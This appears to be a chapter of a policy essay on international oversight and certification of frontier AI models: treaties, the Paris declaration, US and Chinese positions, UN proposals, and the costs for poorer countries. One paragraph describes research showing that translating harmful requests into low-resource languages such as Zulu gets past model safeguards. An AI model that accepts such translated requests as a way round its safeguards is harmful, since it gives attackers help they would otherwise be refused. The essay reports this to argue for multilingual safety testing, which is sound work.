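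The board could rely on national regulators that already had legal power over banks. Few countries have regulators with similar power over frontier AI, so an AI version of the board could review regulators only in those countries.

| Choice | Speed | Legitimacy | Access to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Usually years | Strong among states that ratify it | Can be compulsory if the developer's home country ratifies |
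| Resolution | Months to more than a year | Strong if most states vote for it, but it binds nobody | Voluntary |
| All states | Slow, especially on strict rules | Widest | Depends mainly on the United States and China |
| A willing few | Fast | Weak among countries left out | Good if the group includes the developer's home country or a large market |
| New body | Slow to recruit and fund | Has to build a reputation | Has to negotiate access from nothing |
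| Existing body | Can start with current staff | Inherits its host's reputation and quarrels | Limited by the host's mandate |

### The September call and the Paris declaration

In September 2026 a group of governments asked the UN to consider a new body. Their text (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) first appeared on 21 September with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

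The statement's signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The statement does not mention certificates, but an institution with those powers could support a certification system.

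The power to convene states is the most original part of the statement. OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6.2 Astra in November would have been an obvious occasion for such a meeting. But the statement doesn't define any thresholds or specify who would decide whether a model had crossed one. If developers made that decision, they could avoid a meeting by giving their models lower ratings.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. The signatories included the European Commission, which represents a large market, but not the home governments of the leading developers.

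Seven weeks later Britain, France and Japan signed a related declaration at a meeting hosted by President Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six governments and ten companies, so the list was probably still changing. The signatories welcomed the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, which suggests that the three governments were not opposed to the call's general aims.

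The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. This would be a useful part of an observatory and would not require a treaty. They commit to reporting incidents, sharing information and building early warning systems, and they see value in strengthening existing arrangements so that everyone classifies incidents in the same way. They are more cautious about creating new arrangements, and favour only exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

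The developers' promises contain several loopholes. They promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, and to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious national authority is the American government, which did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Google and Meta did not sign either. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

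The Paris approach still has an advantage over a purely intergovernmental one, because some American companies made commitments without their government's agreement. But it leaves those companies free to stop cooperating.

### The American objection and the Chinese alternative

The Trump administration has consistently rejected global governance of AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not accept a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he called bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely, according to Xinhua's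 *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

The US administration has offered an alternative it calls "innovation sovereignty". In IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, describes this as a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs instead of rebuilding whole supply chains at home. Free-market economies would pursue it through partnerships. These partnerships could spread AI but would not give foreign governments independent evidence that it was safe.

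The worry about bureaucracy is reasonable, since ISO takes about three years to write a standard, but it is a weaker argument against sharing incident reports, which need not delay a release. The administration also doesn't reject all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Helberg saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with allies on some security threats, and the American government's testing centre belongs to the international network of institutes. A technical arrangement among allies therefore has a better chance of American support than a UN agency.

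American companies disagree with Trump about international oversight of AI. The day after his speech, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation on AI, and *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts their request with his position. According to Xinhua, Amodei's suggestions included narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A narrow agreement would be easier to reach than a general certification system, and governments could add testing later.

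American policy could also change. In 2024, under President Biden, the United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty and sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, which passed without a vote. A founding group could start without the United States and let a later president join. Until then, the group would have little access to unreleased American models unless companies offered it. Even close allies have had to ask for access to finished models. At the G7 summit in June, European leaders urged the United States to share its latest models amid concern about recent American export controls, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

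China is more open to international bodies than the United States is. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. At a UN Security Council meeting, China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

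China has also proposed an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. The plan emphasises sharing technology with developing countries and coordinating rules and standards, but is much less specific about inspecting developers. Many poorer governments might prefer it to a safety agency because it offers them access to technology. American officials would be very unlikely to trust a certifier based in Shanghai.

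Support for a UN framework does not commit China to opening its laboratories, since a UN body normally needs a country's consent to inspect anything on its territory. But outsiders can already test some leading Chinese models, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, because the developers publish the weights. Access is therefore a greater problem for the closed American models, and Chinese support for a new body would do little to solve it.

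### The British plan and the UN's deadline

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain intends to take international AI norms to the group in 2027. All six major powers missing from the September call belong to the G20, so the group could bring them into the same negotiation.

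The G20 has no permanent staff and works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. It can set up an institution quickly, as it did with the Financial Stability Board in 2009, but its members were then all trying to contain the same crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage than that crisis, and the United States still opposes global controls. Britain seems more likely to get agreement on a common definition of an AI incident, which Bengio asked for, than on a certifier.

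The UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025 as an annual meeting on subjects such as safe development, the needs of poorer countries and how national rules can work together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) contrasts the UN's invitation to all 193 states with the G7's meeting a few weeks earlier, where a small group of leaders met the heads of AI companies.

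António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue in Geneva were discussing AI in an international forum for the first time. This is a strong argument for the Dialogue's legitimacy. But it is only a place to talk, and the companies with the most important information are not obliged to share it there.

At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on UN members to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise apply the rules, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted members to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework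 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

The deadline is ambitious, since the far weaker scientific panel took 17 months. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading. A General Assembly resolution setting out common principles could be ready by November 2027, but a system of independent oversight covering American companies almost certainly could not. Guterres did not say who would provide the oversight or what should happen to a developer that refused it.

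### One central body or several

Scholars disagree about whether governments should try to create a central institution. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), argue that a powerful new body does not fit current politics, because states are rivals and existing international institutions already struggle to function. They propose strengthening and coordinating the organisations that already deal with AI. American opposition has since strengthened their case.

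Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Council, came to a similar view in the same year. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge, because they doubt that one organisation could handle all the questions of trade, security, human rights and scientific assessment that AI raises. This is partly a prediction, so someone who wanted a central body could agree with it and still regret the outcome.

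Ryan Nabil, an American technology policy analyst, prefers updating existing UN bodies to creating an AI agency. This makes sense for AI with a specific purpose. For example, ICAO already audits aviation regulators and could add questions about software that helps fly airliners. But a frontier model can both write computer code and give medical advice, and no UN agency is responsible for assessing it as a whole.

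Supporters of centralisation reply that having several separate bodies has drawbacks too. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out both sides in a 2020 paper on whether AI governance should be centralised. A single body can have more political weight and avoid duplicating work. It is also cheaper for small countries to attend. With several bodies, states and companies can choose whichever makes the fewest demands, a practice called forum shopping.

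The same paper warns that central bodies can be slow and brittle. They may also have to weaken their rules to attract more members, and a badly designed one could be harder to replace than several small ones. Cihon and colleagues therefore conclude that the value of centralisation depends on the design, which seems right. A founding group would take a large risk by giving one new organisation every task from the start.

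Glenn and other supporters of a UN agency would answer that AGI may arrive before loosely connected bodies can deal with it. Guterres adds that only the UN represents the whole world. Neither argument removes the American veto in practice, but an accident can change what is politically feasible, so it would help to have a design ready.

The case for a single body is also stronger for some tasks than others. Countries would gain from sending serious incident reports to one place, because the same model may cause trouble in several of them. They would gain much less from having one organisation certify every hospital's diagnostic software, because existing medical regulators understand it better.

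In their 2023 review, *AI and Global Governance*, Michael Veale, Kira Matus and Robert Gorwa examine the interests and ideas behind ethics councils, industry governance, contracts and licences, standards, international agreements, and national laws that reach beyond a country's borders. They urge readers to keep asking who benefits.

Moving certification from one institution to another would change who has power over it, even if the technical tests stayed the same. A standards committee gives influence to companies that can spare engineers to take part. The Paris declaration gives it to the developers that helped set its terms, and a European law enforced abroad gives it to Europe. A UN agency would give it to governments, including some that might use "safety" as an excuse to censor chatbots.

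### What poorer countries could gain and lose

Most countries cannot afford their own version of Britain's AISI, so shared testing could save them a great deal. Suppose a basic evaluation team costs *F* dollars a year, and each country spends another *c* dollars on tests for local conditions. A country working alone pays *F* + *c*, while each of *n* countries sharing a team pays

*F*/*n* + *c*.

If 40 countries split a yearly cost of $3 million and each paid another $50,000 of its own, each would pay $125,000 a year instead of the $3.05 million it would pay alone. The countries would still have to find evaluators, who are scarce, and agree on what to test first.

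The local tests matter because models behave differently in different languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into several languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful help for 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the UN panel's brief of November 2026 says that AI models still perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommends that countries test AI in their own languages.

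Testing AI safeguards in African languages would benefit rich countries too. An attacker in London can use a translation program to put a request into Zulu, so people anywhere can exploit a safeguard that is weak in one language. African evaluators would contribute something valuable and have good reason to ask for a say in setting the pass mark.

A lack of computing power is another obstacle. According to Xinhua, participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies help provide shared regional pools of the processors that AI models run on. Guterres also wants a global fund to build countries' capacity. These plans would help countries test published models themselves, though testing closed models would still require the developer's permission.

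Certification could become a barrier to trade. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris declaration to get access to markets. That would be easy for OpenAI, but if the rule grew into compulsory certification for every product that used AI, it could shut out small companies in poorer countries.

Suppose a company in Accra earns $400,000 a year from invoicing software built on Heron. A $40,000 certificate would cost it a tenth of its revenue, while the same fee would be negligible for a company with $40 billion in revenue. If the invoicing software needed a new certificate after every significant update to Heron, the company in Accra might have to pay several times a year. It would be fairer to certify Heron once and let low-risk products built on it rely on that certificate.

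Food safety provides some evidence of how much such rules can hurt exporters. In 2001 Tsunehiro Otsuki and colleagues at the World Bank studied strict European limits on aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in nuts and grain. They estimated that, compared with the international standard, the limits would cut the African exports they studied by 64%, or $670 million, and prevent about 1.4 deaths per billion people a year. But in 2012 Bo Xiong and John Beghin studied African groundnut exports after the rules had changed and found no significant effect. They thought that problems in African production mattered more. Trade barriers are therefore a risk, but exporters may have larger problems that certification would not affect.

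Poorer countries could also lose access to the models they use, because a developer might decide that a small market was not worth the cost of a separate national certificate. Strict rules could exclude open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without a reliable internet connection. The Paris declaration recognises both the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards and the benefits of open weights, but it does not explain how a certifier should weigh them.

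Small countries have little power to demand better terms on their own. At Bridgetown the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted this to be a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse to sell there. It would be harder to refuse the whole Caribbean, and harder still to refuse the African Union, whose members together have about 1.5 billion people. Such groups could also insist on accepting one another's certificates, so that a company would not have to pay for the same test in every country.

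The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet most of its early limits and a fund to help them pay for the changes. An AI agreement could similarly give companies in poorer countries more time and cover the cost of testing. In the ozone negotiations, rich countries had a strong reason to pay, since growing emissions from China and India could have cancelled out their own cuts. They have less reason to subsidise testing for an invoicing company in Accra, so the governments of poorer countries would do well to negotiate the funding before they agree to certification.
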